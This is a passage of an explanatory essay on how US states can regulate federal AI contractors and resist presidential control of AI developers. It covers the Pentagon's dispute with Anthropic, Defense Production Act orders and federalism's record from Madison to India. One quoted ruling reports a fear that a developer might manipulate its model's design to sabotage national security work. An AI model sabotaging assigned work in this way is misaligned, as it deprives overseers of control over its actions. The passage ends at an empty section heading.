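In 2019 California tried to ban private companies from running immigration detention centres. ICE depended on those companies for nearly all its detention space in the state, and one of them, GEO Group, sued. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) the Ninth Circuit ruled, by eight votes to three, that the ban was probably unconstitutional. Although the ban applied to companies, it effectively overrode ICE's decision about how to hold people.

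A federal appeals court also ruled against New Jersey's similar law in 2025, in a two-to-one decision for CoreCivic, which ran a detention centre in Elizabeth. The dissenting judge thought New Jersey had regulated private companies rather than the federal government. That fairly describes the law's wording, but the dissent's reasoning would let a state shut down any federal activity that depends on contractors, which now includes much of the government's use of AI.

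Outside bans like these, contractors have much less protection. The *GEO* court noted that states can impose many laws on contractors that they could not apply to the government. In January 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment that made GEO pay Washington state's minimum wage to immigration detainees who cooked and cleaned at its centre in Tacoma. The judgment raised GEO's costs but did not limit whom ICE could detain.

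Contractors also have a defence against some injury suits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. His father sued the manufacturer under Virginia law. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers it knew about. Without this defence, a state jury could in effect punish a design choice the military had made. An AI developer would struggle to show that the government had approved a defect, because an agency that buys a model usually specifies what it should do, not how its billions of learned numbers should produce the answer. Companies that carry out orders under the Defense Production Act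 have a separate liability shield.

### An AI contractor in San Francisco

Suppose an AI company runs a surveillance model for ICE from a rented office in San Francisco. The model compares camera images with federal files and ranks people for agents to find. No court has ruled on a case like this, so the results below are predictions based on the decisions above.

| State rule | Would it probably hold? | Ground |
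|---|---|---|
| Report serious safety incidents | Yes, unless federal secrecy rules or the contract prevent it | General rule for AI developers |
| Keep personal data secure | Yes | General rule about the company's own conduct |
| Delete a person's file on request | Not if the file belongs to ICE | Control of a federal function |
| Pay the minimum wage and hire without discrimination | Yes | General employment law |
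| Avoid racial bias in the rankings | Doubtful | Depends on who chose the method |
| Obey laws against hacking and wiretapping | Yes, but some employees might be immune | Supremacy Clause immunity |
| Do no work for ICE | No | Discrimination, and control of a federal function |

SB 53's incident-reporting requirement looks safe from an intergovernmental immunity challenge because the Act applies to frontier developers regardless of who their customers are. The bigger obstacles to reporting are the Act's exception for conflicting federal contracts and the federal laws that protect classified information. The legal ground for withholding a classified detail from the state would be preemption rather than immunity.

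Whether state privacy law applies to the company would depend on whether it uses the data for ICE or for itself. If a Californian could make the company erase her from ICE's files, the state would be deciding whom ICE may look for. But if the company kept copies of those images to train a product for shops, California could apply its ordinary privacy rules. To enforce them, the state would need to find out about the copies, which might require a subpoena that the company and ICE would both resist.

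The state has its strongest case in employment law. California could investigate unpaid overtime or the harassment of an engineer without affecting whom ICE arrests. It could also protect an employee who reported a crime, but if the federal government withdrew her security clearance and the company then dismissed her, a state court would probably refuse to review the clearance decision.

Bias in the rankings is the hardest case. Suppose the model ranks people with Spanish surnames higher. If ICE asked for surnames to count, applying California's discrimination law to the company would regulate ICE's choice of targets, and the company would argue that it had only followed a valid federal instruction. The people affected would have to challenge ICE under the federal Constitution. If the company used surnames without telling ICE, California would have a much better chance of enforcing its law,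 because doing so would not override any federal decision.

Immunity from state prosecution also depends on whether the act was authorised. An employee who used the system to track a former girlfriend would have no immunity, because nobody authorised that search. An employee who intercepted calls under a federal judge's warrant would almost certainly be safe from California's wiretapping law, and some courts have extended Supremacy Clause immunity to private people helping federal officers. The difficult case is an interception that an official ordered without the warrant federal law required. An official's order, even a president's, cannot authorise what Congress has forbidden, but the employee would argue that he reasonably believed the interception was lawful. A prosecutor's best evidence against him would be a memo from the company's lawyers warning that it was illegal.

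ICE could avoid most of these state rules by running the model itself, with federal employees in a federal building. California could not then set those employees' working conditions or demand incident reports, because that would be regulating the federal government directly. California would still have authority over the developer that supplied the model, at least while that developer remained a private company.

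## Could state law hinder a president from taking control of an AI company?

States would lose much of their authority over an AI developer if the federal government owned or ran it. A president can seek that control without physically seizing the company, by ordering it to fill military contracts, driving away its customers, buying some of its shares, or reaching an informal agreement with its chief executive. State law can slow some of these methods, but it cannot override a valid federal order, and it does very little to stop a deal that both sides want.

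### Seizing a company without Congress

Federal law is the main protection against an outright seizure. During the Korean War, President Truman took over the steel mills on 8 April 1952, hours before a strike was due to begin. The companies' presidents had to keep running the mills for the government. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

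Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the seizure needed authority from a statute or the Constitution, but later judges have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidents have the most power when Congress has authorised their actions, an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent, and the least when they act against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because Congress had refused presidents this power in 1947.

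If a president took over OpenAI without a statute authorizing it, the company would have a strong case and could sue without a state's help. A state's lawsuit would matter mainly if the company was afraid to sue. The state would then have to prove an injury such as lost tax revenue, and courts have become wary of lawsuits based on such indirect losses.

A president's lawyers would therefore look for a statute that authorises a takeover, and a few come close. A 1948 law lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for defence uses, so it would be hard to apply to a model that the public also uses. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war take control of facilities for wire communication. That might cover a data centre's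 network connections, but hardly the developer that rents the computers. The emergency economic powers at issue in the tariff case apply to property in which foreigners have an interest, so a president could use them to block a company's foreign investors, but not to take over an American company outright. If a court did uphold a takeover under one of these statutes, the Supremacy Clause would override any state law that obstructed it.

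### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a more realistic tool. Title I lets a president require a company to accept a government contract and perform it ahead of other work. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic, in part to prioritize vaccine-related contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

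These priority orders cannot cover contracts of employment, so a president could not use one to make a researcher stay. Under federal regulations, a supplier may also turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. If the Pentagon ordered a model without built-in refusals, the developer would reply that it sells no such product and that its usual terms limit use. The government would say it is ordering the same model and declining a private restriction. No court appears to have decided the question.

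The act no longer lets a president seize property, because Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the remaining powers are temporary and were due to end on 30 September 2026. The stopgap spending law that took effect that month runs until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the act to the same date. If Congress doesn't renew the act by then, presidents will lose the power to issue new priority orders until it does. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025.

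In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to approve a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit is weaker than it looks, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force.

The Defense Production Act also protects companies that obey orders issued under it. Section 4557 of Title 50 rules out damages and penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The section is one of four provisions that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If a secret order prevented OpenAI from publishing a transparency report, California probably could not fine the company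 for not publishing it, and shareholders could not recover damages for their losses from the order. The section doesn't mention injunctions or subpoenas, so California could still demand documents, though the government would argue that secrecy law preempts the demand.

A company may need an actual federal order to benefit from the Defense Production Act. Families of workers who died of COVID-19 sued Tyson Foods over conditions at its pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa. Tyson tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that it had kept the plant open at the federal government's direction. It cited an order on meat processing that Trump had issued under the act. In 2021 an appeals court sent the case back to Iowa's courts because officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to. But in 1976 another appeals court had excused McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late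 after officials informally pressed it to put Vietnam War work first.

### Buying shares or condemning property

In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, weeks after Trump demanded that its chief executive resign. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.

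A president would need Congress to fund a 10 percent stake in a leading AI developer such as OpenAI. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the stake would cost $140 billion, almost 16 times what the government paid for its Intel shares and more than four times the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all its work under the Defense Production Act in 2027. A president could instead ask for a golden share, which requires no money, in exchange for a contract or an export licence.

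State corporate law can slow a deal that gives the federal government control of a company. In 2008 the government took control of AIG, a failing insurer incorporated in Delaware, in return for an $85 billion loan. After a lawsuit in Delaware, ordinary shareholders got a separate vote on whether to create the new shares needed for the government's stake. They voted the proposal down in 2009, but a reverse stock split approved at the same meeting freed up enough shares.

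The federal government can also take property through condemnation, which requires compensating the owner but not getting their consent. States cannot veto this. In *Kohl v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court let the government condemn land in Cincinnati for a post office, reasoning that federal powers would mean little if a state or a landowner could block them by refusing to sell. A state could not protect a data centre even by buying the land under it, because in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) the Court let a company with federal authority condemn land that New Jersey owned.

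Congress has to authorise a condemnation and pay for it, and the statutes usually used for this concern land, not companies or software. Another statute lets the government use copyrighted or patented work without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment. This statute helps a president whose agencies already have a copy of a model, but it doesn't require a developer to hand one over.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

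In early 2026 the Defense Department, which Trump has renamed the Department of War, tried to change the AI company Anthropic's rules without taking any of its property. Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

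On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a designation meant for suppliers that could sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions, which would have treated the same company as essential to national security.

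Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

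Because the department had relied on two procurement statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures 17 days after the company filed and ruled against them permanently on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after officials had taken two of the three measures. The day after the designation became final, an under secretary had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

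Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that, under *Youngstown*, Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using Claude. *Youngstown* protects a company much better against losing its property than against losing the government as a customer.

In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government's appeal in California was still open that month.

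No state appears to have joined either case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs in the Washington case from retired officers, former judges, technology groups and Catholic theologians, but none from a state.

California instead responded through its own purchasing. Soon after Lin's first ruling, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order under which the state reviews new federal supply chain designations itself, Newsday reported. If the state's chief information security officer considers a designation improper, state agencies receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This is clearly legal because a state may choose its own suppliers, but it would replace only a small part of what a blacklisted company loses. Anthropic told Lin that the federal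 measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

States could do little more because the constitutional rights at stake were Anthropic's. If its executives had given in on 27 February, there would have been no retaliation to challenge, and no state could have sued on the company's behalf. Lin also found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A president may therefore be able to control how the government uses a model without controlling its developer.

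### What directors, shareholders and employees can do

When a president relies on pressure or a share purchase, the company's directors still have to agree, and state law limits what they may agree to. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, so a board that sold the government a stake to save a contract would probably be safe. But directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make the company break the law, even at a profit. A president's informal request would not excuse a board that agreed to help with surveillance it knew to be illegal.

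Shareholders enforce these duties, and some of the largest shareholders are state pension funds. Through these funds, states can go to court without proving that federal policy injured them. A fund that owns shares can ask to inspect board records and can sue the directors on the company's behalf. In 2025, Delaware limited the right to inspect mostly to formal board documents, so a fund might find no record of a deal made by phone.

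Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty gives them a legal defense if they refuse a lucrative federal contract, but it doesn't require them to refuse. To enforce the duty, shareholders normally need 2 percent of the shares, or about $40 billion worth if the company were valued at $2 trillion. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic has prepared to go public, and if it does, a state pension fund could easily meet that threshold.

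These protections depend on who controls the votes. If the federal government held most of the voting shares, a president could replace the directors and have the new board propose removing the company's public purpose. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware add a safeguard by leaving its nonprofit in charge of appointing directors.

Employees can make a takeover less useful by leaving, since federal officials may struggle to improve a model without the people who built it. California's ban on most non-compete agreements makes leaving easier, and its whistleblower laws protect some employees who stay and report wrongdoing. None of this would help much if the president mainly wanted to use an existing model, or if AI systems could maintain it.

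### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Four days after Anthropic's loss in Washington, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing an accord with Trump. In the one-page document, the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

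The White House said on 3 December that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These measures are sensible, and California officials want similar ones. They also show how a president can influence the whole industry without giving states anything to challenge. Because the companies agreed to them, there is no federal order for a judge to vacate. The accord also doesn't displace any state law or require states to do anything.

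Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the states lacked standing, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts. A state that suspected the White House of informally asking an AI developer for political favours would have the same difficulty establishing standing.

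States keep some authority over what the companies do under the accord. A state attorney general can sue a company for deception if it announces that its auditors are independent and they are not. State antitrust law still applies when rivals agree on how to run their businesses, though an agreement to hire auditors is unlikely to violate it. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims only if they act under a formal voluntary agreement that federal antitrust officials have reviewed, and the accord does not appear to be one.

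### Which takeovers could states delay or expose?

| Form of control | Could states delay it? | Could states expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure without a statute | Slightly, by supporting the company's lawsuit | It would already be public |
| Valid Defense Production Act order | No | Possibly, through an employee or a subpoena |
| Federal blacklisting | No, but they can keep buying from the company | It would usually be public |
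| Government stake or golden share | Yes, through shareholder votes and lawsuits | Yes, through board records |
| Condemnation that Congress has authorised | No | It would already be public |
| Private understanding with executives | Rarely | Only with a tip or a written record |

Private understandings between a president and an AI company should worry states most, because nobody involved has a reason to sue. A legislature could require developers to report any agreement that gives an outside party a say over a model's behaviour or release. The rule would have to cover agreements with investors and foreign governments as well as the White House. Federal secrecy law would still override it for classified work.

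Some people think a president should have more control over these companies. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A model that can break into critical computer systems may be too dangerous to leave to a private company's security team, and a real emergency might not leave time for months of shareholder litigation.

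That is a good argument for letting the military choose a different supplier, which Lin allowed, and for asking Congress to write rules for the most dangerous models. It is a much weaker argument for a president acting alone. Courts defer most when a president claims an emergency. In April the Washington court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation partly because the country was in an active military conflict. Outside checks therefore matter most when the president's case for avoiding them sounds strongest. In 1952 Truman's officials warned that a steel strike would endanger the troops in Korea. After the Supreme Court returned the mills, the workers struck for 53 days, but military supplies did not collapse as the officials had predicted.

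## Does federalism reliably protect liberty against national executives?

The framers of the Constitution expected the states to be an outside check on the national government. James Madison defended the idea in 1788 in the *Federalist*, a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. American states have sometimes protected people from the national government, as he predicted. But they have also committed some of the country's worst abuses, and in several other federal countries the states did little to stop a national leader from dismantling democracy.

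### Madison's two arguments

In *Federalist* No. 51, Madison argued that dividing power between two levels of government, and then among separate branches at each level, gives the people "a double security". Officials want to keep the powers of their own office, so state officials will resist federal officials who encroach on them. This can work without virtuous officials, but only if they care more about their office than about anything they share with officials at the other level, such as a party.

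Madison, in *Federalist No. 46*, relies on the public instead. He expected people to feel closest to their state governments, which would employ more of them and handle more of their daily concerns. If a federal measure was unpopular in a state, people might refuse "to co-operate with the officers of the Union", the governor would object, and the legislature would create obstacles. Several neighbouring states could do this together, and a general attack on the states' authority would unite them all in a common plan of resistance. If it came to war, he calculated that the largest federal army the country could support, at most 30,000 men, would face state militias of nearly half a million.

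Madison's military argument is long out of date. The state militias he described outnumbered the federal army by more than 16 to 1. Today the regular forces have about 1.3 million members and the National Guard has about 430,000, and the president can federalize the Guard.

His conclusion also overlooks a president whom half the country adores and the other half fears. He reasoned that a federal government that depends on the people won't oppress them, and that the states will easily defeat one that loses the people's confidence. But a president whom half the country supports depends on the people and can still oppress some of them, with help from many of the states.

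Madison worried that majorities would oppress minorities, but he thought this was more likely in a single state than in a large republic. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, he wanted Congress to be able to veto any state law.

### Riker's objection

Political scientist William Riker rejected the link between federalism and freedom in his 1964 book *Federalism*. Magazinnik (2020) sets out Riker's reasoning in *Class 14*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Britain was free without federalism, and Brazil was federal under the dictator Getúlio Vargas, so federalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. The Brazilian example is weaker because Vargas replaced elected governors with his own appointees, which left Brazil with little working federalism.

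Riker's stronger point was that a freedom always benefits particular people. Free speech lets a national minority try to persuade others, but federalism lets that minority make policy wherever it is a local majority. Riker thought the minority that benefited in the United States was white southerners, who used this power to keep slavery and then segregation. He concluded that anyone who disapproves of American racism "should disapprove of federalism".

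He also offered a rule for deciding when to leave a subject to the states:

U + D + E ≤ 0

U is the gain from having one national rule, such as easier trade. D is the cost of reaching a central decision when groups disagree, and E is the cost of enforcing it on people who are attached to their own way of life. Both costs are negative numbers. If U is 5, D is −2 and E is −4, the total is negative (−1), so the states should decide. But white southerners' attachment to segregation makes E more negative, which favours letting them keep it, and the formula has no obvious place for the people they segregated. Riker's simpler alternative was to look at who benefits from federalism and what it produces.

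Riker softened his verdict on federalism after the civil rights reforms, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H* (2022). In 1969 he argued that federalism hardly affects how people are governed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it preserved segregation for decades. He was more consistent about parties. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, explains that Riker linked the centralisation of a federal system to the centralisation of its parties. Riker also thought the popular attachment to the states that Madison described could fade. In a passage quoted by Koessler (2025), he wrote that people who call themselves Americans first have prepared the way for centralisation, unlike people who call themselves Virginians first.

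### Why resistance needs coordination

Someone has to punish a president who breaks the rules. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem. Citizens can stop an abusive ruler if enough of them act together, but few want to act alone. Limits on power last when they are self-enforcing, meaning that rulers do better by respecting them than breaking them.

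The same logic applies to states. Suppose each of two groups of states would lose 3 units from a president's abuse. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance works only if both groups resist.

| What the states do | Loss to a group that resists | Loss to a group that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups resist | 1 | – |
| One group resists | 4 | 3 |
| Neither resists | – | 3 |

Each of the two groups should resist the president if it expects the other to, and give in otherwise. A president can make joint resistance harder by abusing only one group and sharing the gains with the other, which then benefits from not resisting. Madison assumed that an attack on the states would alarm all of them equally, but presidents usually target some states more than others.

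A clear constitutional rule helps because everyone can see when a president has broken it and can expect others to react. If the rule is vague, the president's allies can dismiss the complaint as partisan. A state that objects in every dispute also makes it harder for others to recognise the serious ones.

Weakening the national government isn't a complete answer. According to *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, a national government that is too strong can overpower the states, but one that is too weak lets each state leave the common costs to others until the federation falls apart.

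### Parties as rivals and states as insiders

In their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that parties had replaced institutions as the real rivals in American government. Congress checks a president mostly when the other party controls it. They were writing about the federal branches, but a governor from the president's party has the same reasons to avoid opposing the president, because they share voters, donors and often ambitions.

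Jessica Bulman-Pozen, another law professor, saw a benefit in this. Party rivalry gives opposition states a reason to fight the federal government that institutional pride alone might not, and the states give the losing party somewhere to govern until it wins again. The recent state lawsuits, which Republicans led under Biden and Democrats led under Trump, fit her account.

Politicians treat states' rights as a principle mainly when they are out of power. In *There Will Always Be a New Federalism*, Nathan (2006) called American federalism "opportunistic", shortly after liberals had rediscovered it. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the historian David Kennedy similarly finds endless argument and "frequent reversal of positions" more than a steady growth of national power.

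Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken described a subtler kind of resistance in their 2009 article "Uncooperative Federalism". States run many federal programmes, and the federal government depends on their staff and knowledge. A state can dissent by running a programme differently, as Wisconsin did with welfare in the years before Congress rewrote the national rules in 1996. This lets the state show that another version works, where an outside critic could only argue for one. But the state is also more exposed than an outside critic, because it usually relies on federal money to do the work and federal officials can threaten to withhold it.

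### Slavery and segregation

The northern personal liberty laws are probably the best American example of states protecting people against national power. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793, slaveholders could seize people who had escaped to free states and take them south after a brief hearing. Pennsylvania made it a crime to remove people without following its stricter procedure, and convicted Edward Prigg, who had taken Margaret Morgan and her children to Maryland. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, but Justice Joseph Story wrote that states did not have to enforce the federal law. Massachusetts and other states soon barred the use of their officials and jails to enforce it.

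Congress responded in 1850 with a harsher Fugitive Slave Act that relied on federal commissioners. A commissioner earned $10 for sending an accused person south and $5 for refusing, and the accused could not testify. When marshals arrested Anthony Burns in Boston in 1854, President Franklin Pierce supplied federal troops to get him to a ship bound for Virginia. Massachusetts then passed a stronger personal liberty law, and slaveholders appear never to have recovered another fugitive from Boston.

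Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, the national government threatened liberty on behalf of slaveholders, though the slaveholders' own states were a worse threat. The northern states couldn't repeal the act, and in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859) the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin's judges could not free a federal prisoner. But northern states made the act expensive to enforce by refusing to help. South Carolina, the state most famous for defending states' rights, objected to other states' use of them. When it seceded in 1860, its convention complained that 13 northern states had obstructed the return of fugitives.

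In the segregated South, the states themselves were the threat to liberty. Robert Mickey's 2015 book *Paths Out of Dixie* describes the 11 former Confederate states as authoritarian enclaves inside a democratic country. From the 1890s, the Democratic Party in these states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to keep nearly all Black citizens, and many poor whites, from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904.

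Control of state police, courts and elections protected the South's one-party governments, though Madison had expected such powers to protect liberty. One-party rule also gave these governments influence in Washington. Southern senators faced little competition at home, so they gained seniority, and they used filibusters to kill anti-lynching bills. One-party rule gave way mostly under pressure from the civil rights movement and the federal government. In Mississippi, about 7 percent of eligible Black residents were registered to vote before the federal Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60 percent were by 1967.

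Mickey compared Mississippi, Georgia and South Carolina and found that their leaders gave up power in different ways. South Carolina's leaders mostly avoided open confrontation, while Mississippi's resisted with far more violence. Riker's verdict is therefore right about what state power made possible, but it is too simple about federalism as a whole because federalism also gave Black Americans some states to escape to.

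### Little Rock and Japanese American internment

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to stop nine Black students from entering Central High School in Little Rock, despite a federal court order to integrate it. He withdrew the troops after a judge told him to stop interfering, and a mob took their place. On 24 September President Eisenhower federalized the whole Arkansas Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers, who escorted the students inside the next day.

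Here the president protected liberty against a governor. Eisenhower relied on the Insurrection Act, which the 2025 Guard rulings left largely untouched. If he had needed the governor's consent, Faubus would have won. But the president could not run Arkansas, and Faubus closed Little Rock's public high schools for the next school year. Voters kept re-electing Faubus until he retired in 1967.

California's part in the internment of Japanese Americans complicates the case for both sides of this debate. On 19 February 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment, and the army removed about 120,000 people from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them citizens. State officials had helped persuade him. California's attorney general, Earl Warren, compiled maps of Japanese-owned land near bases and power lines, and told a congressional committee that the absence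 of sabotage so far was an ominous sign. The hostility predated the war, as the state had barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland since 1913.

The state and federal governments therefore threatened liberty together. The federal government at first planned to resettle many of the families inland, but other states made things worse. At a meeting in April 1942, most western governors said they would accept the families only under guard. Governor Ralph Carr of Colorado, the exception, defended the rights of Japanese American citizens. He narrowly lost a Senate race that November. Madison's mechanism failed because the state officials who were supposed to resist the president, and their voters, wanted the same thing he did.

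### Measuring democratic decline in the states

Political scientist Jacob Grumbach argues that the states have recently become a danger to democracy again. For his 2022 book *Laboratories against Democracy* and related work, he scored democracy in each state from 2000 to 2018. His main index used a statistical model to weight 51 measures, such as voter registration rules, waiting times at polling places and how fairly legislative maps turned votes into seats. He then compared changes in scores in states where a party gained control with changes elsewhere. Republican control substantially reduced a state's score, while closer competition between the parties explained little. North Carolina's score fell especially far after Republicans took its legislature in 2010.

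Grumbach's index gives heavy weight to gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party, and Republicans drew many more maps than Democrats after 2010. Democrats also gerrymandered in Illinois and Maryland. Rules that look restrictive may also have little effect. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons studied strict voter identification laws from 2008 to 2018 and found no significant effect on registration or turnout. Grumbach has good evidence that election rules diverged between the states, but weaker evidence on how much that changed who could vote.

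Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak (2024), in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, accept that states can harm democracy but think Grumbach overlooks conditions under which states also obstruct a national autocrat. The two claims are compatible because a state that controls its elections can use that control to protect democracy or to harm it.

National groups can also work through the states. Magazinnik summarises research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez on the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network that wrote model bills for state legislators who had little staff or experience. Republican states passed very similar laws on voter identification and unions after 2010. If many legislatures take their bills from the same source, the states are a weaker safeguard than their number suggests.

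### Germany and Russia

Prussia contained about three-fifths of Germany's people and had a large police force. On 20 July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree from President Paul von Hindenburg to remove Prussia's Social Democratic-led government. After deadly street fighting near Hamburg, he claimed it had failed to keep order.

The Prussian ministers went to court instead of calling out the police. They had lost their majority that April and were governing as caretakers. With millions unemployed, a general strike looked hopeless. In October the court ruled that Papen could take over Prussia's administration temporarily but could not stop its ministers from representing it in the upper house of the national parliament. Papen kept control of the police, so when Hitler took power in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring gained command of them without having to fight a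 state government.

The Nazis took over the remaining states within weeks by using an emergency decree issued after the Reichstag fire and appointing commissioners to run state governments. A law of 30 January 1934 abolished the state parliaments and transferred the states' sovereign powers to the national government. Kaufman and colleagues note that West Germany's postwar constitution banned any amendment that would abolish its federal structure. That ban addresses what Hitler did in 1934, but not Papen's earlier takeover of Prussia, which involved no constitutional amendment.

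Russia's regions lost their independence more slowly. In 2000 Vladimir Putin placed them under seven of his envoys and began removing governors from the upper house of parliament. After the Beslan school siege in 2004, he ended direct elections for governor and instead chose candidates for regional legislatures to approve. The Constitutional Court upheld the change the next year. Direct elections returned in 2012, but candidates needed signatures from local councillors, most of whom belonged to the ruling party.

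Many of the governors had been petty autocrats themselves, so the public had little reason to defend them. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism* suggests that an overly strong centre can take so much from the regions that they no longer gain from the federal bargain.

Regional governments are a weak check on the centre if it decides who runs them. The Centre on Constitutional Change's *Federalism and Regime Change* found that where regional elections survived a change of regime, central manipulation of them usually increased, though in Mexico it slowly declined between 1945 and 1995. Changes of regime had much less effect on regions' powers, especially over money. An autocrat can leave a loyal governor's powers intact.

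### India and Venezuela

Article 356 of India's constitution lets the national government suspend a state's elected government and rule the state directly, a procedure known as President's rule. The constitution allows this only when constitutional government in the state has broken down, but prime ministers often used it against opponents. After winning the 1977 election, the Janata government dismissed nine state governments run by the Congress party. Indira Gandhi of Congress returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine state governments run by her opponents.

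India's Supreme Court restricted the use of President's rule in *S.R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994). The judges held that courts can review a proclamation and restore a state government that the centre removed unlawfully, and that a vote in the state legislature should normally settle whether a government has lost its majority. They still upheld the dismissal of three state governments run by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), on the ground that these had endangered India's secular order.

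The Supreme Court enforced the ruling in 2016, when it undid President's rule in two states where Prime Minister Narendra Modi's BJP government had imposed it. But Kaufman and colleagues describe another method used under Modi, in which centrally appointed officials interfered with elected governments in Delhi and Puducherry. In 2019 his government also ended the statehood of Jammu and Kashmir, India's only Muslim-majority state, and ruled it from the centre.

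The BJP also won state elections, growing from 5 state governments in 2013 to 21 of 29, alone or in coalitions, by March 2018. Opposition states still refused to carry out a citizenship law that discriminated against Muslims, and they slowed parts of Modi's agenda. But they did not stop India from falling below the study's threshold for a democracy by 2019, although some specialists on India dispute that classification.

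Venezuela's states had much less power to resist the national executive. Voters began electing governors directly in 1989, and the opposition later held rich states such as Zulia and Miranda. But the states got nearly all their money from the national government and had no control over courts or elections. President Hugo Chávez sent oil revenue through national programmes and local councils that he controlled. By 2004 the opposition held only two governorships.

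### Brazil under Bolsonaro and the United States in 2020

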